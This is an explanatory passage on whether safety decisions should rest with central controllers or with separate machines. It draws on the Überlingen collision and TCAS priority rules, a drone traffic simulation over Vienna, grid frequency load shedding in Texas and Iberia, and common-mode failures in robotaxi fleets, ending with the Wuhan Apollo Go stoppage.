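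### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later the TCAS units on the two aircraft, which had coordinated correctly, issued their own orders. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigation agency BFU, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed.

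| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 36 | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows | Advisory to climb, while the crew follows the controller's order to descend |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | Still descending |
| 13 | Crew reports its "TCAS descent" to Zurich | Still descending |
| 8 | Descending at about 2,600 feet per minute | Advisory to climb faster |
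| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller had also given the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the Boeing. According to Flight International, he said it was at two o'clock (ahead and to the right) when it was at about ten o'clock (ahead and to the left).

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the danger too late and ordered the descent when it could no longer guarantee the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending despite the TCAS advisory to climb. The BFU also found that the international and national rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested.

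Johnson (2004) was commissioned to review the investigation. His *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* put more weight on the maintenance in Zurich that night, which had removed tools the controllers relied on. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses that had similarities to the accident.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed its onboard advisory while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either source's instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had treated that source as the authority. The aircraft met 1,110 feet below their original height, so if the Boeing had ignored its advisory and stayed level while the Tupolev descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If the Tupolev had climbed as its equipment instructed, they would have moved apart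 vertically.

### Why the advisory prevails

In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 so that a pilot must follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A rule that the controller always prevails would also have made the crews act consistently.

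The main argument for this choice is that the equipment has fresher information. EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organisation, compared the equipment with controllers in a bulletin it was preparing when the aircraft collided. A controller's radar picture was updated every 4 to 10 seconds and showed height in steps of 100 feet. The height shown for a climbing or descending aircraft could be wrong by up to 500 feet. TCAS II updated its data every second and could read heights in steps of 25 feet from the better transponders. It also worked out a solution and displayed it to the crew in under a second, whereas a controller had to notice the conflict, think of a solution and explain it over a busy radio channel.

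The equipment also gives both crews compatible orders at the same time. The Zurich controller could not have made his order compatible with the Boeing's advisory, because he didn't know about the advisory until the crew told him, 13 seconds before the collision.

Leaving such a decision to machines acting independently is safe partly because a collision harms both aircraft, so a computer that protects its own aircraft also protects the other. Car B, by contrast, could protect itself by harming car A. If a resolution advisory ever had to save one aircraft by endangering another, fresh data alone would be a poor reason to leave the choice to the first aircraft's computer.

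Something close to this can happen when there is a third aircraft. In one of the seven encounters that EUROCONTROL described, a Boeing 737 and a smaller ATR 72 were at about 7,000 feet when the 737 received an advisory to climb and the ATR received one to descend. The 737's pilot obeyed the controller instead and descended. The ATR's equipment therefore ordered a faster descent, which took the ATR towards a third aircraft at about 5,000 feet. EUROCONTROL calculated that if both pilots had followed their advisories, each would have needed to move only 300 feet. In another encounter, both pilots followed their advisories, one of them against a clearance to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart. EUROCONTROL chose these cases to persuade pilots, so they are poor evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

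Pilots' eyesight was no better a guide. A Boeing 747 crew ignored an advisory to climb because they could see the other aircraft, a DC-10, and their airline's procedures gave priority to what pilots saw. They descended into the path of the DC-10, which was descending as instructed, and passed about ten metres beneath it. The last-second escape manoeuvre injured passengers and flight attendants.

TCAS's priority over the controller is narrow and brief. A traffic advisory doesn't allow a pilot to leave an assigned path, and warnings about the ground or dangerous wind take precedence over TCAS alerts. Under the FAA's rules, once a crew reports that it is following a resolution advisory, the controller must not contradict the advisory. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft separated from others until, for instance, it returns to its assigned altitude. The controller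 must still warn nearby aircraft, whose crews may not know about the manoeuvre.

TCAS II has limits that no priority rule can remove. It gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and with several threats at once it may not find an advisory that gives full separation from all of them. Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS causes some near collisions but reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. That estimate depends on pilots following the advisories. After Überlingen and a near miss in Japan in 2001, engineers changed the software in version 7.1 to better handle a "vertical chase", in which one crew goes against its advisory and both aircraft climb or descend together.

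### Too low for an advisory

Near the ground, crews may have no resolution advisory to follow. TCAS II gives none below 1,100 feet above the ground when an aircraft is climbing, or below 900 feet when it is descending, according to Wagner. Engineers set these limits because aircraft routinely fly close together near airports, and crews would otherwise receive many unnecessary orders. ACAS Xa currently has the same limits.

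On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter about 280 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's pilots had received a traffic advisory about 19 seconds earlier, at roughly 450 feet. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and the jet was too low to receive the stronger alert, a resolution advisory. The NTSB's chairwoman presented the agency's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). She reported that the equipment had worked as designed and that the pilots would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory if they had received one.

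Investigators simulated the encounter with newer equipment. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but under today's limits it still would not have issued an order to climb. Lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with the unfinished ACAS Xr cut the simulated risk by more than half without any change to the jet's limits.

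That is strong evidence about one encounter, but it doesn't show that 300 feet is the right limit everywhere. A lower limit would also produce more orders to pilots who are busy landing and in no danger. Homendy describes a similar problem with controllers' alerts, citing an estimate that 81% to 87% are unnecessary and warning that so many false alarms may make controllers slower to react to a real one. The NTSB (2026) therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits for ACAS Xa first, and to require them only if the study finds them safe. It also asked for ACAS X to be installed on new airliners and to replace TCAS on existing ones.

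Congress has concentrated on giving pilots more information. House and Senate negotiators have agreed on a measure to that end, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). It would require most aircraft that must already broadcast their position to carry, by the end of 2031, equipment that also receives other aircraft's broadcasts and alerts the crew. Congress had not passed the measure as of 8 December 2026. In the NTSB's simulation, such a receiver would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where to look.

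The higher layers had failed before the last one began to operate. The approach centre had agreed to deliver arrivals to the tower four miles apart, but about 40% of the time they arrived closer together. Tower controllers made room by asking some pilots to switch to another runway, and the jet was making such a switch when it collided with the helicopter. The controller had also approved the helicopter crew's request to stay clear of the jet by sight, at night, with five airliners approaching from the south. About 20 seconds before the collision, he checked that they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it, but the helicopter was transmitting, which blocked most of that instruction.

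Here too, the centre handed a decision to one of the machines, or at least to its crew. A resolution advisory deserves priority because it rests on fresh measurements and comes with a matching order for the other aircraft, so Überlingen doesn't support handing over decisions in general. The helicopter crew had less information than the controller, and the jet's crew had no part in the arrangement. The NTSB's probable causes included the system's overreliance on visual separation and the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

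Better planning might have kept the jet on its original runway. The approach centre had owned a metering system for at least ten years and had trained controllers to use it, but had never switched it on. The FAA started limited use in October 2025 and planned full operation by March 2026. The software automates the scheduling, but controllers still give the instructions that keep aircraft on schedule.

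### Drones over Vienna

The accidents at Überlingen and Washington show how layers of control can fail, but they can't show whether central or independent control works better overall. To compare them, a European research project simulated thousands of delivery drones over Vienna under three kinds of control. *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, reports the results.

In the central version, one authority planned every flight before take-off, including where each drone would be at each moment. It first spread the flights over 16 altitude layers to minimise conflicts, then delayed departures to remove the rest. The drones had no means of avoiding each other in flight. In the decentralized version, each drone planned its own route and avoided others by changing speed or height. A central service still published congestion information, which drones could use to change their routes.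 The hybrid version combined central planning with avoidance in flight.

The researchers ran each version at five traffic densities, from about 1,660 drones to about 8,290, and repeated every scenario nine times with different random traffic. They also tested winds of up to 5 knots and up to 100 "rogue" aircraft that ignored all the rules. They counted an intrusion when two drones came within 32 metres horizontally and 25 feet vertically of each other, and a conflict when two drones were on course to do so within ten seconds.

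Without advance planning, drones got into far more conflicts, around ten times as many at the highest densities. But they resolved most of them, and the decentralized version had about as many intrusions as the central one. The hybrid had the fewest intrusions at every density. It also clearly had the longest delays, which grew quickly as traffic increased.

| | Central | Hybrid | Decentralized |
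|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per flight | Fewest | Slightly more than central | Most by far |
| Intrusions | Similar to decentralized | Fewest | Similar to central |
| Average delay | Low | High | Low, rising slightly with traffic |
| Spread of delay | Wider than decentralized | Below central in lighter traffic, above it in heavy traffic | Narrowest |
| Extra intrusions from rogue aircraft | Similar to decentralized | Fewest | Similar to central |

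Wind had little effect on the central plan at 1 or 3 knots but caused more intrusions at 5, as expected of a schedule that relies on drones being where they should be. More surprisingly, the ability to dodge helped drones against rogue aircraft only when central planning had also spread out the traffic.

CORDIS's *Metropolis 2*, the project's summary on the European Commission's research site, concludes that joint central planning was no safer than purely reactive avoidance, even in simulations without random disturbances. This is a fair account of the three designs the project tested, but it doesn't show that central control in general is no safer. The planner tried to minimise unsolved conflicts, and a better planner might have left fewer. Veytia and colleagues also point out that drones flying above narrow streets have few options whoever directs them, so the street network may have determined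 much of the result.

The hybrid's advantage is even harder to interpret because three competing teams each designed one version and its airspace. The hybrid team charged drones extra for flying over the city centre, so many took a ring road around it. At its busiest, the centre held about half as many drones as in the other versions. Drones on a ring road also all fly in roughly the same direction at similar speeds, which prevents many conflicts. The hybrid was still the safest after adjusting for the number of drones over the centre, but by a smaller margin.

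The airspace also distorts the comparison of delays. The ring road made trips longer, and the hybrid kept so many layers free for avoidance manoeuvres that it had only half the cruising space of the central version. So the long delays were partly caused by this particular map. Running all three kinds of control in identical airspace would help separate the effect of the airspace from the effect of the control. But it wouldn't be entirely neutral, because central planning benefits from a rigid grid and independent drones need more freedom, so testing each kind of control in several airspaces would tell us more.

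The researchers used the standard deviation of arrival delays to measure how evenly delay fell on the drones. If four drones are each 10 minutes late, the standard deviation is zero. If three are on time and the fourth is 20 minutes late, it is about 8.7 minutes, even though the total delay is half as long. A system that delays every drone badly can therefore still have a low standard deviation. The decentralized version had a low average delay as well as a low standard deviation.

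The decentralized version probably spread delay more evenly because independent drones resolve conflicts by making many small changes of speed and height, while a central planner holds particular flights on the ground. The hybrid also held flights on the ground, and in heavy traffic it delayed some drones much longer than others. Some of this unevenness was intended, because the flights had four levels of priority, with emergency missions at the top. A system that makes a parcel wait for an emergency flight will score worse on evenness than one that delays both equally. Veytia and colleagues call the decentralized version the most equitable, which is right only if equity means equal delay.

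Drone traffic management mostly relies on planning before take-off. In the European Union, rules that have applied since January 2023 let authorities designate "U-space" areas, where each drone flight needs authorisation from a certified service provider. Special operations such as emergency flights take priority, and otherwise the first request gets the airspace. The United States has relied more on operators coordinating among themselves. In 2024 the FAA allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas by exchanging flight plans through shared software. Neither arrangement needs a single controller that weighs every flight against every other. First come, first served is easy to apply, but it gives the best routes to operators who can book early, which puts on-demand services such as food delivery at a disadvantage.

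## Local action that adds up: cutting electricity demand

Unlike the independent drones over Vienna, devices on a power grid can adjust without detecting one another, because a shortage anywhere on the grid lowers the frequency of the current, which each device can measure at its own socket.

### Why frequency falls when supply is short

A grid carries alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe, and conventional generators turn in step with it. If customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency drops.

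At first the frequency falls, in hertz per second, at a rate of

f₀ × s / 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, s is the shortfall as a share of demand, and H is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the whole demand by itself. If H is 4 seconds and a 60-hertz grid is suddenly 12% short, the frequency falls by 0.9 hertz every second.

That is dangerous because turbines can't run slow for long without damage, so power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and each one that does makes the shortage worse. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state, and its *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) limit how soon plants there may disconnect. A conventional plant must stay connected for at least nine minutes between 58.4 and 59.4 hertz, but for only two seconds between 57.5 and 58. At 57.5 hertz it may disconnect at once.

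The generators on a connected grid keep one another synchronized, so the frequency is nearly the same everywhere. *Design and Stability of Load-Side Primary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment that compared the frequency at a high-voltage substation with that at wall sockets around a city in Montana. The socket readings were accurate enough for household appliances to use in responding to a shortage. In the first seconds after a disturbance, the frequency can still differ between distant parts of a grid, but it soon settles on a common value.

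### Relays that cut demand in steps

An under-frequency relay measures the frequency at its own location and disconnects a circuit when the reading falls below a set value. ERCOT's August 2026 guide gives the following thresholds, along with a replacement set that was to take effect no earlier than 1 October 2026.

| Frequency (hertz) | Total demand cut, August 2026 | Total demand cut, replacement |
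|---|---|---|
| 59.3 | 5% | 5% |
| 59.1 | 5% | 10% |
| 58.9 | 15% | 15% |
| 58.7 | 15% | 20% |
| 58.5 | 25% | 25% |

These are minimum amounts. The relays may wait no more than half a second before acting. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) describes the replacement as increasing the steps from three to five and adding a minimum delay of a tenth of a second.

Suppose the grid with a 12% shortfall has no spare power plants to start. At 59.3 hertz the relays cut 5% of demand, which leaves a shortfall of 7%, so the frequency keeps falling, though more slowly. At 58.9 hertz they cut another 10%. They have now cut 15% to cover a shortfall of 12%, so 3% of demand has lost power unnecessarily.

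Five equal steps would also cut 15% in this case. With an 8% shortfall, though, they would stop at 10%, while the August table would again cut 15%, seven points too many. Delays can increase the excess. At 0.9 hertz per second, the frequency would fall another 0.45 hertz if a relay used its full half second. That is more than the gap between 59.3 and 58.9 hertz, so the second step could start before the first had taken effect.

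Engineers accept cutting somewhat more demand than necessary because too small a cut leaves the frequency falling, whereas the operator can reconnect customers once the frequency has recovered. Under ERCOT's guide, local utilities may swap one disconnected district for another after the relays have acted, so that no customer stays off for too long. They need ERCOT's approval to reduce the total amount of demand disconnected.

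Each relay cuts power automatically when the frequency falls to its threshold, but the utility has chosen in advance which circuits get relays and what threshold each one uses. ERCOT tells utilities to spread these circuits across the region and to ignore which company sells the customer electricity. During an emergency, nobody has to choose who loses power, though a household whose circuit has a 59.3-hertz relay will lose it more often than one whose circuit has a 58.5-hertz relay.

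The relays also can't handle every shortfall. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, calls them a "last resort" in *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. An earlier version of the standard, *Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-006-2*, required planners to design for shortfalls of up to 25%. A larger shortfall can be too much for the relays, as happened in part of the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, when a series of line failures cut the area off from the rest of the grid with far too little generation for its demand. The relays couldn't stop the fall in frequency and the area's grid collapsed immediately, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

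### How separate devices can find the least total cost

A relay cuts off a whole circuit, whether a household on it is running a ventilator or heating an empty garage. Individual appliances can reduce their demand instead. In a trial that ended in 2007, an American national laboratory fitted 200 household appliances with controls that cut their consumption when the grid's frequency fell below 59.95 hertz. A clothes dryer, for example, would switch off its heating element but keep turning the drum. According to one estimate that Zhao and colleagues cite, appliances suitable for this made up about 18% of peak demand in the United States, more than the 13% that grids had to hold in reserve.

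But which devices should give up how much? A central controller could collect every owner's costs and calculate the cheapest allocation. Zhao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified grid, the devices can reach the same allocation without a controller or any messages. They wrote the problem as

minimize Σ [ cⱼ(dⱼ) + d̂ⱼ² / 2Dⱼ ]

subject to Σ (dⱼ + d̂ⱼ) = Σ Pⱼ

Here j labels a place on the grid, and Pⱼ is the change in supply there, which is negative when a plant fails. The term dⱼ is the change in demand from adjustable devices, within fixed upper and lower limits, and cⱼ(dⱼ) measures the resulting discomfort or lost output for their owners. Some equipment, such as motors, automatically draws less power as the frequency falls. The term d̂ⱼ is the change in its demand, and Dⱼ is how strongly that demand responds to frequency. The second line requires the total change in demand to match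 the total change in supply.

The solution gives each adjustable device a simple rule:

dⱼ = (cⱼ′)⁻¹(ωⱼ)

where ωⱼ is how far the local frequency is from normal and cⱼ′ is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of changing demand by one more unit. In a shortage, a device gives up power until the marginal cost matches the drop in frequency, or until it reaches its limit. It needs to know only its own cost curve and its own frequency reading.

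Suppose the grid is 12 megawatts short and two groups can help. Giving up x megawatts costs the owners of water heaters x²/2 and a factory 3x²/2, so the next megawatt costs the heater owners x and the factory 3x. If the frequency signal settles at a strength of 9, in the same units as these costs, the heaters give up 9 megawatts and the factory gives up 3. That covers the shortage at a total cost of 54. Splitting it equally, at 6 megawatts each, would cost 72. (The example leaves out the motors.)

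Total cost is lowest only when cutting the next megawatt would cost every participant the same. If it cost the factory more than the heater owners, moving a little of the burden to the heaters would save money. The rule makes marginal costs equal for all devices below their limits, because the grid settles at one common frequency and each of these devices matches its marginal cost to that frequency.

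The second is that the frequency can't settle until supply and demand balance. If the devices have cut their demand too little, the generators keep slowing down and the signal gets stronger. If they have cut it too much, the generators speed up and the signal weakens. The frequency therefore acts like a price that rises until a market clears, but the physics of the generators sets it, so nobody has to run the market. Zhao and colleagues showed that the equations for the grid's motion are the steps of a standard optimization algorithm, and that the grid reaches the optimal allocation from any starting point.

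So devices that act independently can minimize a total cost. In the example, the heater owners lose three times as much power as the factory because that makes the total cost smaller. The same mechanism can serve other aims. If a regulator gave every device the same cost curve, whatever its owner's real circumstances, they would all give up the same amount of power. Zhao and colleagues note that any rule for responding to frequency minimizes some cost function, whether or not its designer had one in mind.

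Participants must also report their cost curves honestly. A factory that claimed a cost of 9x²/2 instead of 3x²/2 would give up only 1.2 megawatts and leave the heaters to give up 10.8. The proof takes the costs as given, so it doesn't address misreporting. The same problem arises when cars broadcast how badly they need room.

Several other assumptions limit the result. Each further unit of demand cut must burden users more than the last, and the burden must change smoothly. That suits thousands of water heaters taken together better than a ventilator, which is either on or off. The disturbance must be small, and the supply must not keep changing. The formula leaves out limits on how much power a line can carry, and the burden assigned to the motors was chosen partly because its form makes the algorithm match the physics. The model also leaves out the generators' own speed controls. A follow-up,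 *Decentralized Primary Frequency Control in Power Networks* (2014), includes them.

Even in theory, the devices can stop the frequency from falling further but cannot return it to normal, because the remaining drop is the signal that keeps demand low. Another mechanism, usually a central one that acts within about a minute, has to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. If there is no spare supply, someone also has to decide who goes without power for the next several hours.

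Zhao and colleagues assume that voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, is fixed at every point on the grid. This later proved to be their most important assumption.

### Ordered outages

When a shortage lasts, operators switch to ordered load shedding, in which the control room sets how many megawatts to cut and local utilities choose which districts lose power. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorizes its operators to order such cuts, including when relays have already acted but the grid needs more relief. ERCOT divides the total among the utilities roughly by their share of peak demand, and each utility then disconnects circuits, ideally for a short time each.

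The central operator therefore decides how much harm there will be, and local companies decide who bears it. This division is practical because a city utility can't calculate the statewide shortage, and ERCOT, which knows the state of the whole grid, doesn't know which circuits feed hospitals, as the utility does.

How long each household loses power depends on how many circuits can take turns. If the utility must cut a share q of demand, and the circuits available to rotate carry a share r, each of those circuits is off for a fraction q/r of the time. With a 10% cut, each customer loses power for 2.4 hours a day if all circuits rotate. If only circuits carrying half the demand are available, their customers lose it for 4.8 hours. When r falls to 10%, the same customers are off all day because no other circuits can take a turn.

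### Texas, February 2021

Something close to that happened in Texas during a severe cold spell, when power plants and their gas supplies froze while demand for heating set winter records. ERCOT ordered the first cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021. Supply kept falling, and by about two o'clock it had ordered 10,500 megawatts of cuts. The total later reached 20,000 megawatts, roughly a quarter of what ERCOT estimated customers would otherwise have used. In a joint report in November 2021, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC called it the largest manually controlled load shedding event in US history.

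The frequency had meanwhile dropped to about 59.30 hertz, just above the first relay threshold, so the relays didn't act. But plants could disconnect after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz. The frequency had been below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds when the ordered cuts brought it back up, with less than five minutes left.

The relays were designed for a sudden drop, and a frequency that lingered just above their threshold didn't trigger them. ERCOT's guide now includes three extra "anti-stall" steps for this situation. Relays can cut 1.5% of demand once the frequency has been at or below 59.5 hertz for 90 seconds, another 1.5% after 120 seconds, and another 1.5% after 150 seconds. These steps were optional for utilities in the August 2026 text, but a revision due with the new relay thresholds would make them compulsory.

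The ordered outages lasted almost three days, until just before midnight on 17 February. More than 4.5 million people lost power, according to the federal report, some of them for as long as four days. A University of Houston survey found that 69% of respondents on the ERCOT grid had lost power at some point that week, for an average of 42 hours. Their longest single outage averaged 31 hours, so for many people the outages did not rotate between areas as rolling blackouts are meant to. The Texas health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold.

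Exempt circuits were a large part of the reason some utilities struggled to rotate outages. Utilities don't normally cut circuits that serve hospitals, water plants or other critical sites, so everyone else on those circuits keeps power too. Utilities also had to hold back the many remaining circuits that carried under-frequency relays, because a relay can't relieve the grid by disconnecting a circuit that is already off. With both groups excluded and a quarter of demand to cut, some utilities had few circuits left to rotate. Austin's city utility disconnected every circuit it considered available and had none to swap in.

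These two sensible protections pushed the harm onto a smaller group. If a quarter of demand must be cut and all circuits take turns, each is off for six hours a day. If exemptions and relay reserves take half the circuits out of the rotation, the rest are off for twelve hours. Under ERCOT's current guide, operators may let the relay reserve fall below 25% when they need those circuits for an ordered cut. This spreads the outages more widely but leaves less protection against a sudden failure.

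The exemptions also missed critical gas facilities. The federal investigators found that most of the natural gas facilities they surveyed had never been registered as critical. Without that registration, operators who see only megawatts can't tell a gas compressor from a shopping centre, and utilities cut power to some of the equipment that supplied fuel to power plants. This deepened the shortage that the cuts were meant to relieve, although frozen equipment was the larger cause of the gas shortfall.

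Researchers agree that the outages fell unevenly but disagree about the pattern. In the 2021 report *Frozen Out in Texas*, Juan Pablo Carvallo and colleagues compared satellite images of night-time lights before and during the blackout. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to go dark as predominantly white areas, and income differences didn't explain the gap. Cheng-Chun Lee, Mikel Maron and Ali Mostafavi used data on digital activity to study Harris County, which includes Houston, and found more extensive and longer outages among both low-income and minority groups.

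The two studies cover different places and measure different things. A satellite passing at night records whether an area is dark at that moment, while activity data can track an outage through the day but depend on who uses the devices that generate them. Neither source records which switches a utility opened, so it is hard to distinguish districts the utility chose to cut off from districts where ice brought down a line. Both methods found a racial gap, so the evidence for one is fairly strong. The evidence on income is weaker, and neither study shows that anyone intended the result.

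Exemptions could produce such a gap unintentionally. A house that shares a circuit with a hospital or a downtown office district stays warm, and some groups are more likely than others to live in such places. Formal rules for sharing outages and laws on who goes first might correct this, but the circuits limit both unless utilities install switches that can separate the hospital from its neighbours.

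### The Iberian blackout

The relays nearly had to act in Texas and would probably have helped there, but when they acted in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, both countries still lost all their power. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the official investigation's final report, describes it as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The trade publication Digital Substation reported that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900.

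Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth without being used up. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Motors and heavily loaded transmission lines absorb reactive power, but lightly loaded lines produce it. Voltage on a grid can therefore rise too high when too little power is flowing through its lines.

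Half an hour before the blackout, the operators noticed oscillations in power and frequency across the grid. They reconnected lines and reduced exports to France, which calmed the oscillations but left many lines carrying less power, and the voltage rose. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as the rules then required. When a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, which raised the voltage further.

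Then plants began to disconnect. Their protective equipment did so to avoid damage from high voltage, in some cases at settings lower than the rules allowed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, and ENTSO-E's briefing give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
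| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, Iberia starts to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each loss reduced the power supply and also removed something that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose and disconnected more plants. Rooftop solar panels were disconnecting at the same time, and the grid operators couldn't see most of those losses. Including earlier reductions, Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 80 seconds.

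That would have been manageable if it had been only a shortage. It was about 8% of the combined demand of the two countries, which were still connected to the rest of Europe. The relays measured a falling frequency and cut demand, as designed. Power Magazine reports that the investigators found the relays' performance consistent with the requirements.

But cutting demand can raise the voltage. In *Iberian blackout*, a 2026 lecture, the power engineer Janusz Bialek of Imperial College London argues that it did so here. The disconnected customers had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power and keeping the lines loaded. When the relays cut them off, the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. That reduced the frequency further, which triggers relays to cut still more demand.

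ENTSO-E's briefing supports part of this account. Its diagram of causes includes a "further loss of reactive power absorption of load & generators" during the collapse, but the briefing doesn't attribute that loss to the relays or estimate how much they raised the voltage. Customers' equipment could also have contributed, since it can disconnect by itself when the voltage is too high. Still, the cuts probably did raise the voltage, because Bialek's mechanism follows from ordinary physics and fits the official sequence.

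They are less likely to have decided the outcome. By 12:33:19, when load shedding began, the chain of disconnections was well under way and Iberia's grid was already falling out of sync with neighbouring grids. The investigators' simulations showed that more spinning machinery would have slowed the fall in frequency but wouldn't have prevented the loss of synchronisation. Load shedding was the wrong remedy and may have sped up the collapse, but leaving everyone connected would probably not have saved the grid.

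The relays could also worsen a shortage by disconnecting a circuit that was supplying power to the grid. A circuit that once only used power may now have enough rooftop solar panels to produce a surplus on a sunny afternoon. ERCOT partly addresses this by telling utilities to keep certain registered local generators and batteries off the circuits with relays. The Iberian investigators recommended "reverse-power blocking", which prevents a relay from disconnecting a circuit that is supplying more than it uses.

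Relays disconnect some customers when frequency is low, on the assumption that customers are using too much power. For most of the history of electric grids that assumption was safe. In Iberia, however, the frequency was low because high voltage was driving generators off the grid, and the relays acted on frequency alone, so they could not distinguish the two causes. The proof by Zhao and colleagues does not cover this case either, because it holds voltages fixed and ignores reactive power. Devices following their rule would have measured the frequency accurately and reduced demand at the least total cost, while the voltage kept rising.

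Central operators also helped to bring on another emergency through the measures they used to calm the oscillations. They had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage, but in Spain staff had to switch these on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The investigators therefore recommended more local automation as well as better oversight. They want shunt reactors to switch on automatically, and wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power based on the voltage they measure. They also want emergency plans that detect a rapid rise in voltage before the older protections fail. Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and none of its plants had disconnected before 12:33:18, but its grid still went down because it was connected to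 Spain's.

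## Single points of failure and failures that machines share

In the Iberian blackout, power plants disconnected themselves because each measured too high a voltage. No central controller had to fail first, so leaving decisions to separate machines protects a system against only some kinds of failure.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. If every car in a fleet needs permission from one server before it moves, that server is a single point of failure. A common-mode failure happens when separate machines fail at the same time because they share a fault, an input or a rule. If every car runs the same software and it misreads a new road sign, all the cars that meet the sign fail together. Removing the server would not prevent this failure, because the flaw is in the software in each car.

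The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. A spare server helps when the first one breaks down, but a spare copy of the faulty software will misread the sign just as the original did. Protecting against a shared fault requires something that works differently.

### Half a stopped car a day

Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On average, one car breaks down every two days. About 61% of days have no breakdowns, and five or more cars break down on the same day only about once in sixteen years, so a tow truck and a dispatcher can handle the breakdowns.

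Now suppose the cars never break down on their own but depend on a server that fails on one day in 1,000 and stops them all. The average is still half a stopped car a day, but now all 500 stop in the city's streets on the same day, about once every 2.7 years.

The company could remove the server and let each car drive on its own. But if the cars share software, some of their breakdowns may have a common cause. Reliability engineers often describe this with a number, beta, the share of each machine's failures that strike all the machines at once. If p is the chance that a given car fails on a given day, the chance that the whole fleet fails together that day is beta × p.

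| Arrangement | Average stopped cars per day | How often ten or more stop on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Cars fail independently | 0.5 | Once in about 17 million years |
| One server stops every car | 0.5 | Once in 2.7 years |
| No server, beta of 1% | 0.5 | Once in about 270 years |
| No server, beta of 10% | 0.5 | Once in about 27 years |

Even with a beta of 1%, when the shared fault causes only 1 in 100 breakdowns, it causes practically all of the bad days. It is also very hard to detect in advance, because such a fleet has a 98% chance of running for five years without a mass stoppage. A clean record therefore doesn't show that a fleet has no shared fault.

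The model spreads shared faults evenly over time, which is too optimistic. Real faults tend to appear on days when something unusual affects every car at once, such as a software update or a power cut. Buying software from two suppliers, with 250 cars on each, would make mass stoppages half as large but twice as frequent. Although the average number of stopped cars would not change, a city that can cope with 250 stopped cars but not 500 would be better off.

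### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On a Tuesday evening, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic across Wuhan. The police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, The Next Web (2026) reported. Nobody was injured, although videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars. Passengers could open the doors, but many didn't want to step out into fast traffic, and some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

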